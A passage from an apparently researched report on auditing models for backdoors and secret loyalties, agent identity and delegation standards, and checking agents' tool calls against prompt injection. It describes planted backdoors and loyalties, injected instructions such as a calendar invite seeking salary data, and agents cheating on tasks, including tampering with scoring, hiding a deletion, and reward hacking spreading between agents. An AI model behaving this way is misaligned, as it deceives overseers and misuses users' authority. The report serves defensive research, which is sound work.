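- prompting the model without the usual chat format
- letting the model write both sides of a conversation.

They repeated this at five levels of access, which differed in what the auditor already knew. Each percentage below is the share of 150 responses (30 per method) that revealed the real loyalty.

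| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the condition and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly gave the best result for a single method at the fourth level, revealing the loyalty in 5 of 30 responses. Three more models, trained on data with rarer poisoned examples, revealed it in at most 0.7% of responses at that level.

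A real auditor would probably do worse than the table suggests, because models under this kind of pressure often invent secret loyalties. The model that judged the responses flagged 106 of them across the study, and a manual check confirmed only 71. Lamerton and Roger could tell the real confessions from the invented ones because they knew what they had planted.

They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with the model under test. Its scores barely distinguished the loyal models from untrained ones at the first four levels. At the fifth, human readers found loyal-looking behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations with the three loyal models, but also in 70% of those with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. A harmful answer to an extreme prompt is therefore poor evidence of loyalty. Repeating the audit with other names is more informative. In tests of the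 7-billion-parameter model with the five original methods, 18% of responses revealed loyalty to the real principal, compared with 4 to 8% for four other politicians.

The samples were small, and Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that their training produced an especially narrow behaviour, which gives an auditor few chances to see it. They did not test methods that look inside the model, which they suggest may work better.

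### Examining the model's internals

Some tools read the values a model computes while processing a request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on these values detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50%. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), several detectors scored above 94% on a simple trigger, but those that read internal values did worse on a complex one. Both results concern inputs that set off the backdoor, so the tools are better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to clearing one before release, when the auditor may have no example of the trigger.

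Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner from 2026, can detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. It uses the fact that models tend to memorise poisoned examples and repeat fragments of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of clearing all 13. For a backdoor that produced varying insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

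The scanner's premise may fail for less literal triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose backdoor activated when users seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

Another detector looks for backdoors in the way fine-tuning changed the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the detector flagged every backdoored model in the tests, but also two of six clean models, which had trained at a lower learning rate (the setting that determines how far each step moves the weights). Correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms without missing a backdoor. The detector's threshold is set using clean models, and one model family had only one left for setting it. An auditor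 who does not know exactly how a suspect model was fine-tuned should expect more false alarms than the corrected figure suggests. A verified training record would help the auditor choose clean models that make a fair comparison.

All these error rates are for backdoors. Secret loyalties raise a further problem because any capable model has learned a great deal about prominent politicians and companies. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that this ordinary knowledge may be hard to distinguish from a disposition to serve one of them. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests looking for signs that a model is evaluating whether to act for a principal, even when it doesn't act, but this is still only a research proposal.

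Further training may not remove a hidden behaviour, so it is not a reliable substitute for detection. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors persisted through safety training, and training against known bad behaviour sometimes hid a backdoor instead of removing it. A newer method has removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger, but only in the models its developers tested.

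### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy, but even with better tools it may not be able to detect this backdoor.

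Goldwasser and colleagues prove two negative results about efficient tests, meaning tests whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

- **Tests that only query the model.** If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier such that no efficient test can find even one input on which the original and the altered version differ.
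- **Tests that also see the weights and the training data.** For two simple kinds of model, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network.

In the constructions behind the second result, the trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. A record of the data and the procedure would therefore be correct. Publishing the random numbers afterwards would not reveal the tampering, because no efficient test can distinguish them from properly generated ones.

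Nobody has proved the second result for a modern language model, which is very different from the two simple kinds of model. If the assumptions about hard problems turned out to be false, the theorems would no longer be supported, but that alone would not give auditors a working detector.

#### Controlling the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a verifier could check the training and also control the source of the randomness. The verifier could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them jointly, in which case one honest server would be enough. Choi and colleagues' rule for proof-of-training-data also limits the trainer's choice of starting weights by deriving them from a hash of the dataset. This remedy suits a customer who specifies the whole procedure and buys only computing power. It is much harder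 to apply when the trainer also supplies the expertise and designs the procedure.

Customers can also try to disable a backdoor in the finished model. A few more rounds of training might disrupt it, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors survive this. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes to the inputs are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for larger changes.

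#### A reply for poisoned data

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, replies that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot get this kind of protection. The labels mark which inputs are triggers. Suppose the attacker trains a model on a certain number of labelled examples. The finished backdoor misses a fraction ε₁ of the triggers and fires by mistake on a fraction ε₀ of ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and use the resulting model to predict which inputs are triggers. The defender's predictions are then about as good as the attacker's backdoor:

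share of wrong predictions ≤ max(ε₁, ε₀)

Poisoning therefore cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender can reconstruct any rule it does install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no setting produced a working backdoor whose rule the defender could not reconstruct.

Kaneko's result does not contradict the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, because it excludes attackers who alter the weights or the random numbers. It offers reassurance about outsiders who can only plant data, but little about a dishonest developer. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger. Investigators may have some after an incident, but an auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate has none, and Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem.

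### How much the risk matters

Forethought, a research group, argues that secret loyalties could become catastrophic once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors and pass the loyalty on. Forethought wants research to start now because defences take time to develop, and companies may need years to build systems that record all their training data. It also suspects that AI companies cannot yet reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for another. An attacker who could do that would not need to poison the training data.

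In the same January 2026 note, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest otherwise for narrow loyalties. A broad loyalty would affect a model's behaviour in more situations and might be easier to catch, but nobody has built one to test.

Banerjee and Aarne stress that the DeepSeek R1 case was the work of one person and that a state could do far more. They do not expect market incentives to lead to investment in the necessary defences, so they recommend that the US government organise attack exercises, write security standards and fund research on detection.

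Dave Banerjee, co-author of that report, is more optimistic about the defender's position in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. Banerjee compares secret loyalties with misalignment, in which a model acquires goals that nobody intended, and gives five reasons why loyalties should be easier to defend against:

- A defender can imitate the attack and study the traces it leaves.
- The attacker will probably instruct an AI research assistant in ordinary language, and the company can monitor those instructions.
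- One attacker is unlikely to reach every company, so models from different companies can check each other.
- A company that catches an attacker can lock that person out, whereas misalignment may return in the next training run.
- The list of plausible principals is short, perhaps 25 of high priority and 500 to 2,000 if it includes company insiders.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also argues that the focus on a specific principal gives auditors a useful starting point. This argument is weaker than it appears. Even when Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors the right name, at the fourth level of access, only 3 to 6% of responses revealed the loyalty. They consider it too expensive to test every combination of principal and condition. The comparison between companies would also fail if one company pulled far ahead, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than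 not.

Banerjee claims only that the problem is easier than misalignment, and doubts that companies have the monitoring and security it requires. The monitors also need protection. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. Banerjee and Aarne's defences therefore include restricting and monitoring what a deployed model can do, which does not depend on finding the hidden behaviour.

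## Establishing which agent is acting and for whom

Restricting what an agent does requires knowing which agent it is. Suppose a program sends a bank a request over the internet to pay a hotel $540 from a customer's account. The bank wants to know which system this is, which company operates it and whether the customer authorised the payment. A shop or another agent would need the same information, while a newspaper's website may only need to identify the system and its operator.

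### Names and addresses

A web request normally includes a User-Agent, a line of text meant to identify the sending program. Any program can put any name there. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that even honest agents may give a browser's name, because they run a real browser and need pages to display properly. Websites can also check the internet address a request comes from, but this is weak evidence of who is using the address, because many operators rent their machines from a cloud company that owns the addresses. An agent could instead agree on a secret password with every website it visits, but this is impractical beyond a few partners.

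In August 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding its crawler. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred bots, and found that Perplexity's service could still answer questions about their contents. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came from other addresses under the name of an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this, saying Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Cloudflare was not neutral, because it sells tools for controlling bots, and outsiders could not determine who had sent the requests from names and addresses alone.

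### Signed web requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a better method called Web Bot Auth. Meunier (2025) presented two early drafts to the IETF's web protocol group in May 2025. The current draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, became a working group document on 1 September 2026. It uses digital signatures in four steps:

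1. The agent's operator creates a pair of signing keys.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, which is a small file at a fixed address on its own website.
3. The agent signs each request. The signature covers at least the name of the website it is visiting, the address of the directory, the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
4. The website fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, finds the key with that fingerprint and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.

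If the signature is valid, the website can use the directory's address as the agent's name, for example to limit how many pages the agent may fetch. The operator can change its keys without losing its reputation, because the address stays the same. If the website cannot reach the directory, Meunier and Major advise recording the request as unverified rather than genuine or forged.

The protection a signature gives depends on what it covers. If it covers only the website's name, someone who obtained the request could reuse the signature for any page and any action on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of at most 24 hours. The agent can also sign the page address and the type of action. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which would contain an order or a payment instruction, unless the agent includes a hash of the body. Their draft makes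 this hash optional because most bots only read pages, but a bank or a shop would have good reason to require it.

The draft has no way to revoke a key. An operator whose key is stolen can remove it from the directory, but each website will accept the key until it refreshes its copy of the directory. In the draft's example, a website may keep its copy for a day.

There is little evidence on adoption. *Web Bot Auth*, an online explainer, reports that Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI use the method in production, but its account of the standard's progress is out of date. Meunier and Major mention deployments that still send an older format but do not name them. They also list public tools in several programming languages, but only Cloudflare's follow a recent version.

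Signatures can prevent a bot from impersonating another bot, but a bot can still hide its own identity by sending unsigned requests, which make up most web traffic. Its operator can also abandon one directory address and set up another. Meunier and Major say that the protocol is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. It would therefore not have stopped the conduct that Cloudflare alleged, though it could have protected Perplexity from blame for requests signed by someone else.

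### Identifiers for individual agents

A key directory typically identifies a company or a service, which may run millions of agents at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes a separate identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People who deal with the instance could then look up whether it has certain safety certifications, whom to investigate after an incident and whom to ask to shut it down.

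*AICID* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems that write scientific papers. It is based on ORCID, a register that gives human researchers a permanent number. Each AICID record names the underlying model and its version, the human operator and the date of creation. The operator has to log in with an ORCID account, so a program cannot register itself. The login ties the record to a person but does not verify that the named model did the work.

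### Passing on limited authority

Even if the bank knows who operates the agent, it does not know whether the customer authorised the payment. Web Bot Auth leaves this question to other standards. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that fetches a page through a remote browser run by another company. Both can sign the request, but their signatures do not show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

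The simplest way to authorise an agent is for a user to give it their password. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as common. The agent can then do everything the user can, and a service such as a bank may be unable to tell the two apart.

Most proposals for delegation build on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting limited access. For example, a customer can let a budgeting app read their bank transactions for 90 days by logging in at the bank and approving the access. The bank issues a token, a credential with a limited scope and an expiry date, and the app presents it with each request, so the app never sees the customer's password. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds a second token with information about the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes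 extending these tokens to describe agents too, and adding a central server where users can set one policy for all their agents.

#### Chains of agents

OAuth assumes a single handover, from a person to an app, whereas agents often pass tasks on. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to plan a trip. The assistant asks a booking agent to find a hotel, and the booking agent asks a payment agent to pay for it. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one before it had:

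payment agent's authority ⊆ booking agent's authority ⊆ assistant's authority ⊆ customer's authority

The symbol ⊆ means "lies within". The customer might have $10,000 in the account and allow the assistant to spend $1,500 on travel. The assistant might then allow the booking agent $600 for a hotel, and the booking agent might authorise one payment of $540 to one hotel.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires the receiving system to check every link in such a chain and recommends a time limit on each. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) want some conditions checked at the time of use. For instance, an employee could let an agent read their mailbox only while the agent operates inside the company's network. An ordinary token cannot adapt this way because its contents are fixed when the server issues it.

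According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain trace the authority back to the person who granted it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a research system by Prakash that records each handover in a growing chain of tokens. The system reportedly verifies a token in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attacks in its tests. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Banks, shops and agent developers still need to agree on a common format.

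Even when each agent's authority is narrow, their combined results may reveal information that the user has no right to see. Tallam gives the example of two agents that each have permission to read a different dataset, and a third that merges what they find. The merged answer may reveal something that neither dataset would reveal alone.

#### Withdrawing authority

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with a narrow scope, and points to an OAuth extension that makes the sender prove it holds a matching private key. *AI Identity* describes keeping the real credential in a vault and giving the agent only a reference to it. A thief can't use the reference, and the owner can cancel it to withdraw access.

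Expiry times protect less against a fast agent than against a person. If a service checks only the expiry time, the number of actions an agent can still take after its user withdraws permission is at most

actions per second × seconds until the token expires

If an agent takes 10 actions a second and has five minutes left before its token expires, it could take 3,000 more actions. Tallam reports a proof by Parakhin that a limit on the number of actions works better than a time limit. If the agent has to renew its permission after every 50 actions, it can take at most 50 unauthorised ones, however fast it works. Parakhin found a 120-fold reduction in unauthorised actions compared with the time-based method.

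### A purchase from instruction to receipt

Payment companies have begun to apply these ideas. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. An intent mandate records what the user wants to buy and within what limits. A cart mandate fixes the items and the price, and a payment mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent was involved. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, is meant to help shops distinguish approved shopping agents from other bots. The agents sign their requests using the web standard that underlies Web Bot Auth.

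In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) set out a more detailed design for companies. They work for ChainIT, which sells identity and payment systems, so the paper is a vendor's account of its own product. The purchase of an office printer illustrates how the design works.

The office manager first grants an agent authority to buy printers from three named suppliers, for up to $400 each, until the end of the month. The grant also limits total spending. The system records who made the grant and which company rules allowed it. The agent finds a printer for $380 and proposes the purchase. At this point the agent's credential is for research and proposals, and the payment software will not accept that credential.

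The system then hashes the exact transaction, including the payer, the supplier, the amount and the currency. A program with fixed rules checks the proposal against the grant. The system also reserves $380 of the budget so that two agents buying at the same moment can't both spend the same money. A purchase within the limits needs no further approval, but if the supplier is new or the price is too high, a person with the necessary authority has to approve that exact hash.

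Finally, the system issues a single-use credential for this transaction only. The payment software checks the credential, uses it up and makes the payment. The company keeps a sealed record of the grant, the checks, any approval and the result, and adds a linked record for any later refund. If the wrong printer arrives, this record should help establish whether the manager granted too much authority, the agent proposed the wrong item or the supplier sent something else.

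If the limits on an agent are so tight that it constantly asks for approval, people may start to approve requests without reading them. NIST compares this with attacks in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepts one.

### The NIST project

In February 2026, NIST asked for comments on a possible project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should last for only one task. They also asked how an agent could prove that it is authorized to take a specific action, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes instructions hidden in content for instructions from its user. The standards under consideration include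 OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own cryptographic identity.

The project would start with agents inside organisations, where one organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. This is a reasonable start, but it postpones the harder case of a bank that receives a request from an agent it has never dealt with.

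In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses. NIST had also separately requested information about agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies, in which companies such as Okta and Cloudflare called for unique credentials, limited authority and revocation at machine speed. Respondents agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a foundation but are incomplete for agents. Several of these companies sell identity or security products and would benefit from such requirements.

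NIST has since published a summary of the comments on its February paper and opened an online resource hub. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, now invites feedback on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). As of November 2026, the centre had not yet published a draft project description. It plans to eventually build an example system in its laboratories and publish a practical guide.

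### Whom a key identifies

A valid signature identifies an accountable key holder, such as the company that operates an agent, which helps a bank that wants to know whom to contact or sue. But the operator can replace the model behind the agent without changing the key, so the signature does not show which weights are running. Establishing that takes separate tests of the model. A model with a secret loyalty could also hold a valid credential.

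The signature also does not show whether someone has misled the agent. If a hotel's web page contains a prompt injection, the payment agent may sign a valid request to send money to the wrong account. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose. Narrow authority limits the loss, to $540 in the earlier example. If the service enforced the restriction to one hotel, it would prevent the payment altogether. Someone still has to decide whether to allow each action, even when the credentials are valid.

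### Privacy

Identifiers that work everywhere could also reveal a great deal about the people behind the agents. If an agent acts for one person and uses the same identifier at a bank, a pharmacy and a newspaper, those organisations could combine their records and track that person's activities.

Meunier and Major accept that their protocol reduces anonymity. They suggest that a key should represent a company or a role, so that a request reveals to a website only which company's assistant sent it. In the August 2026 version they prohibited keys tied to a specific person, but in the September version they only warn that such keys make tracking possible. They also recommend changing keys and avoiding long-lived identifiers. Changing keys does little to protect someone whose agent has its own directory, because the directory's address stays the same.

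Another reply is to require identifiers only where the stakes justify them. Chan considers them most warranted when an AI system could greatly affect the world, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people. This seems sensible. A bank already knows its customer and needs to tie the agent to that person, while a newspaper can limit excessive traffic by knowing only the operator.

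Web Bot Auth does not require agents to sign their requests, and Meunier and Major let each website decide how to treat unsigned ones. If most websites rejected unsigned requests, people could no longer use agents anonymously in practice, even to read the news.

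## Checking and recording each action an agent takes

A valid credential identifies who is responsible for an agent, but a system must still decide whether to allow each of the agent's actions. Most of these actions are tool calls, in which the model sends other software a request, such as to read a file, send an email or make a payment. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 publications on how to control such calls and conclude that a program outside the model has to make the decision, because a model trained to follow rules will usually follow them, but training can't guarantee it.

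### How often models break the rules

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

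| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so models next to each other in the table may be in the wrong order. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is still far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

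Even the model with the best result cheated too often to rely on. A company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 tasks a day like those in the test could expect it to cheat on about 80.

Stricter instructions can reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Under the strictest instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models an instruction not to cheat made cheating more common.

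Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. The rate was still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A company that catches one agent cheating therefore has reason to check the others that saw the cheat.

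Surapani and colleagues regard training as a useful first filter that reduces the number of bad calls a model proposes. They give several reasons for not relying on it alone. Nobody can verify that a model will obey its rules whatever text an attacker gives it. A model's good behaviour leaves no record that anyone applied a policy. And because training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, a model may learn to satisfy the measure instead.

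An outside check can stop some kinds of cheating but not others. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was using and did not report it. A rule against deleting other teams' files would have prevented this. But an agent that writes a program that passes the visible tests without solving the problem may use only actions that any sensible policy would allow.

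### One tool call, from proposal to record

Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. A second agent finds a flight for $847 and wants to pay for it. In a well-designed system, the call goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes the call. It writes a structured request that names the payment tool, the amount, the card and the airline. The model cannot run the tool itself.
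2. A separate program, called a policy enforcement point, intercepts the request. It looks up who delegated the task, what they allowed, when they allowed it and where the details of the request came from.
3. The program compares the request with a written policy. Here the policy allows one flight to Tokyo on the right date, for up to $1,500, on the user's own card.
4. The program allows the call, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval.
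5. The program records the request, the decision and the rule behind it. If it allowed the call, it also records the result.

How much checking a call needs depends on what could go wrong. Surapani and colleagues suggest letting low-risk reads proceed with only a narrow permission and a log entry, but requiring a person's approval for payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes of permissions. They argue that a bare question such as "Allow this action?" is of little use because people cannot see what authority they are lending. In their view, the screen should show the exact action, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request, and should let the person grant, narrow or refuse the permission.

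A simple permission lookup takes microseconds, but Surapani and colleagues estimate that a full check of the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of the data may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, a job with 200 calls would take 20 seconds longer. Skipping the check for minor calls or reusing old decisions would save time, but an attacker could exploit either shortcut.

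An approval can also go out of date before the action happens. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. A program that treats the order as already approved would still submit it. In Shajari's design, each version of the agent's authority has a number. The order carries the number 41 but the current version is 42, so a final check rejects the order before it reaches the broker. Shajari tested the design only for trading, using a simulated broker.

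### A refused call

The review also describes a call that the system refuses. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, but one of the invitations contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address.

1. The system issues a permission to read that week's calendar. The permission does not cover sending or changing anything.
2. The assistant asks for the calendar entries, and the enforcement point allows the call.
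3. The invitations arrive. The system labels their text as untrusted, because it came from other people.
4. The assistant, following the line in the invitation, asks the personnel system for the user's salary. The enforcement point refuses, because the personnel system is outside the permission and the request originated in untrusted text.
5. The assistant asks to send an email to the outside address. The enforcement point refuses again, because the user never granted permission to send anything and untrusted text may not trigger such an action.
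6. The enforcement point records both decisions, the rules that applied and the untrusted source, and links the record to the user's session.
7. The user reviews the refusal, and can confirm it, approve the action once or approve a narrower version.

Neither refusal requires the system to recognise the line as malicious, so an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing it, as they might against a filter that looks for suspicious wording. The example is hypothetical, so it does not show how often a real system would label the text correctly.

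The outcome also depends on where the check takes place. Surapani and colleagues work through the same email with the check in different positions:

| Position of the check | What it can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The proposed tool and the recipient | That the request came from the invitation, and any call that takes another route |
| Around the email tool | The recipient | The invitation, so it cannot tell this email from one the user wanted |
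| At the entrance to the email service | A valid credential and an outside recipient | The task, so it must refuse all outside email or let this one through |
| In the program that coordinates the agents | The task, the invitation and the email | Calls that bypass the coordinating program |
| Inside the email service | Every email that reaches it | Usually everything except the holder of the credential |

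A check close to the model can use more information about the task, but it is easier to bypass than a check close to the resource. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks. The coordinating program can use the task information to decide whether to approve a call, and the service can refuse any call without that approval.

### Prompt injection as borrowed authority

The line in the invitation is a prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a failure of authorisation, though people often describe it as a failure of the model to understand which text to obey. The person who wrote the invitation has no right to the salary data, but the assistant may have access to it. If the assistant obeys, it uses the user's authority on the writer's behalf. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its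 legitimate powers for them.

Indirect prompt injection now also occurs outside research. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to trick AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

On this view, a defender should measure what an agent has permission to do when it reads an injected instruction, because the harm depends on that much more than on how clever the text is. An agent that can only read public web pages can do little damage even if it obeys every instruction it finds. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend requiring fresh authorisation before an agent that has just read untrusted content sends or deletes anything or makes a payment.

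Filters are not enough. Suppose a filter and a well-trained model together stop 98% of injections. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a poor summary, but not if it is an irreversible payment.

A model that rarely cheats may not be the best at resisting injections. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's injection test, but they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% success rate over 15 attempts.

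Agents with a memory are exposed to injected instructions for longer. An agent may save a passage from a web page and read it weeks later as part of its own notes. Unless the system keeps the passage labelled "untrusted", the agent will then treat it as trustworthy, even though no person has decided that it is. Agents that work together can also pass injected instructions to one another.

### Progent, CaMeL and AgentSpec

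Researchers have built several systems that limit what an agent can do if it obeys an injected instruction. A common test is AgentDojo, in which agents carry out ordinary tasks while some of the content they read contains an attacker's instructions. A useful defence has to block the attacks and still let the agent finish its work.

#### Privilege rules in Progent

Progent checks every tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. A rule might let an assistant send email, but only to addresses inside the company. The rules can change during a task, but a change that gives the agent more authority requires approval (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*).

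Progent's developers reported in 2025 that it cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 41.2% to 2.2%. A later version of their paper gives 0%, with the agent's usefulness largely intact. The protection depends on who may change Progent's rules and on whether each tool does what its description says. A rule that limits whom an agent may email also doesn't restrict what the agent sends to a permitted address.

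#### Separate plans and data in CaMeL

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions. That model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts the values the plan needs from the untrusted text. A custom interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call.

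Suppose a user asks an assistant to send their sister the confirmation number from a hotel's email. The plan is to find the email, extract the number, look up the sister's address and send the message. A hidden instruction in the email cannot add a payment to this plan, even if the model reading the email follows it. The instruction could still make the model extract the wrong number, so CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than the accuracy of the data.

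Some tasks no longer work with this defence. CaMeL's developers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Fixing the plan first makes it hard to do tasks where the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do next.

A newer version extends the design to groups of agents. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes work by Peters-Gill and colleagues in which no attack succeeded on the MultiAgentDojo benchmark. On a separate benchmark, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than when each agent had its own safeguards.

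Even if a defence stops all 300 independent attacks in a test, the true attack success rate could still be about 1%, and an attacker who studies the defence may do better than the attacks in a benchmark. CaMeL's design is stronger evidence of its security than its test score, because it prevents untrusted text from changing the plan. The design provides this protection only if the interpreter and the policies are correct.

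#### Runtime rules in AgentSpec

AgentSpec lets a developer write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not on a list of known payees, the system must ask the user. The rules can stop dangerous actions caused by prompt injection or by the agent's own mistakes.

AgentSpec's developers reported in 2025 that it prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated household robots. The checks took milliseconds. These figures are not comparable with those for Progent and CaMeL, because AgentSpec's tests measured risky actions in general rather than how often an attacker succeeded. When a language model wrote the rules, AgentSpec caught about 87% of the risky code. Zhou and Zhang write that the correctness of all such systems depends on whether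 the written rule preserves the restriction its author intended.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An enforcement point records each decision, but an ordinary log file is easy to edit. A hash chain, like the one in Training Witnesses, makes edits detectable. If someone changes the third entry in a log of 1,000, the third hash and every hash after it change. An auditor who has kept only the last hash can recompute the chain and find that the new last hash doesn't match the saved one.

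The auditor has to get that last hash from somewhere safe. Someone with full control of the log could change the third entry, recompute the other 997 hashes and present a chain that looks consistent, or cut off the last 50 entries. Operators therefore sign the latest hash at regular intervals and store it elsewhere, for example in a public log that only allows additions. Anything written since the last stored copy can still be changed.

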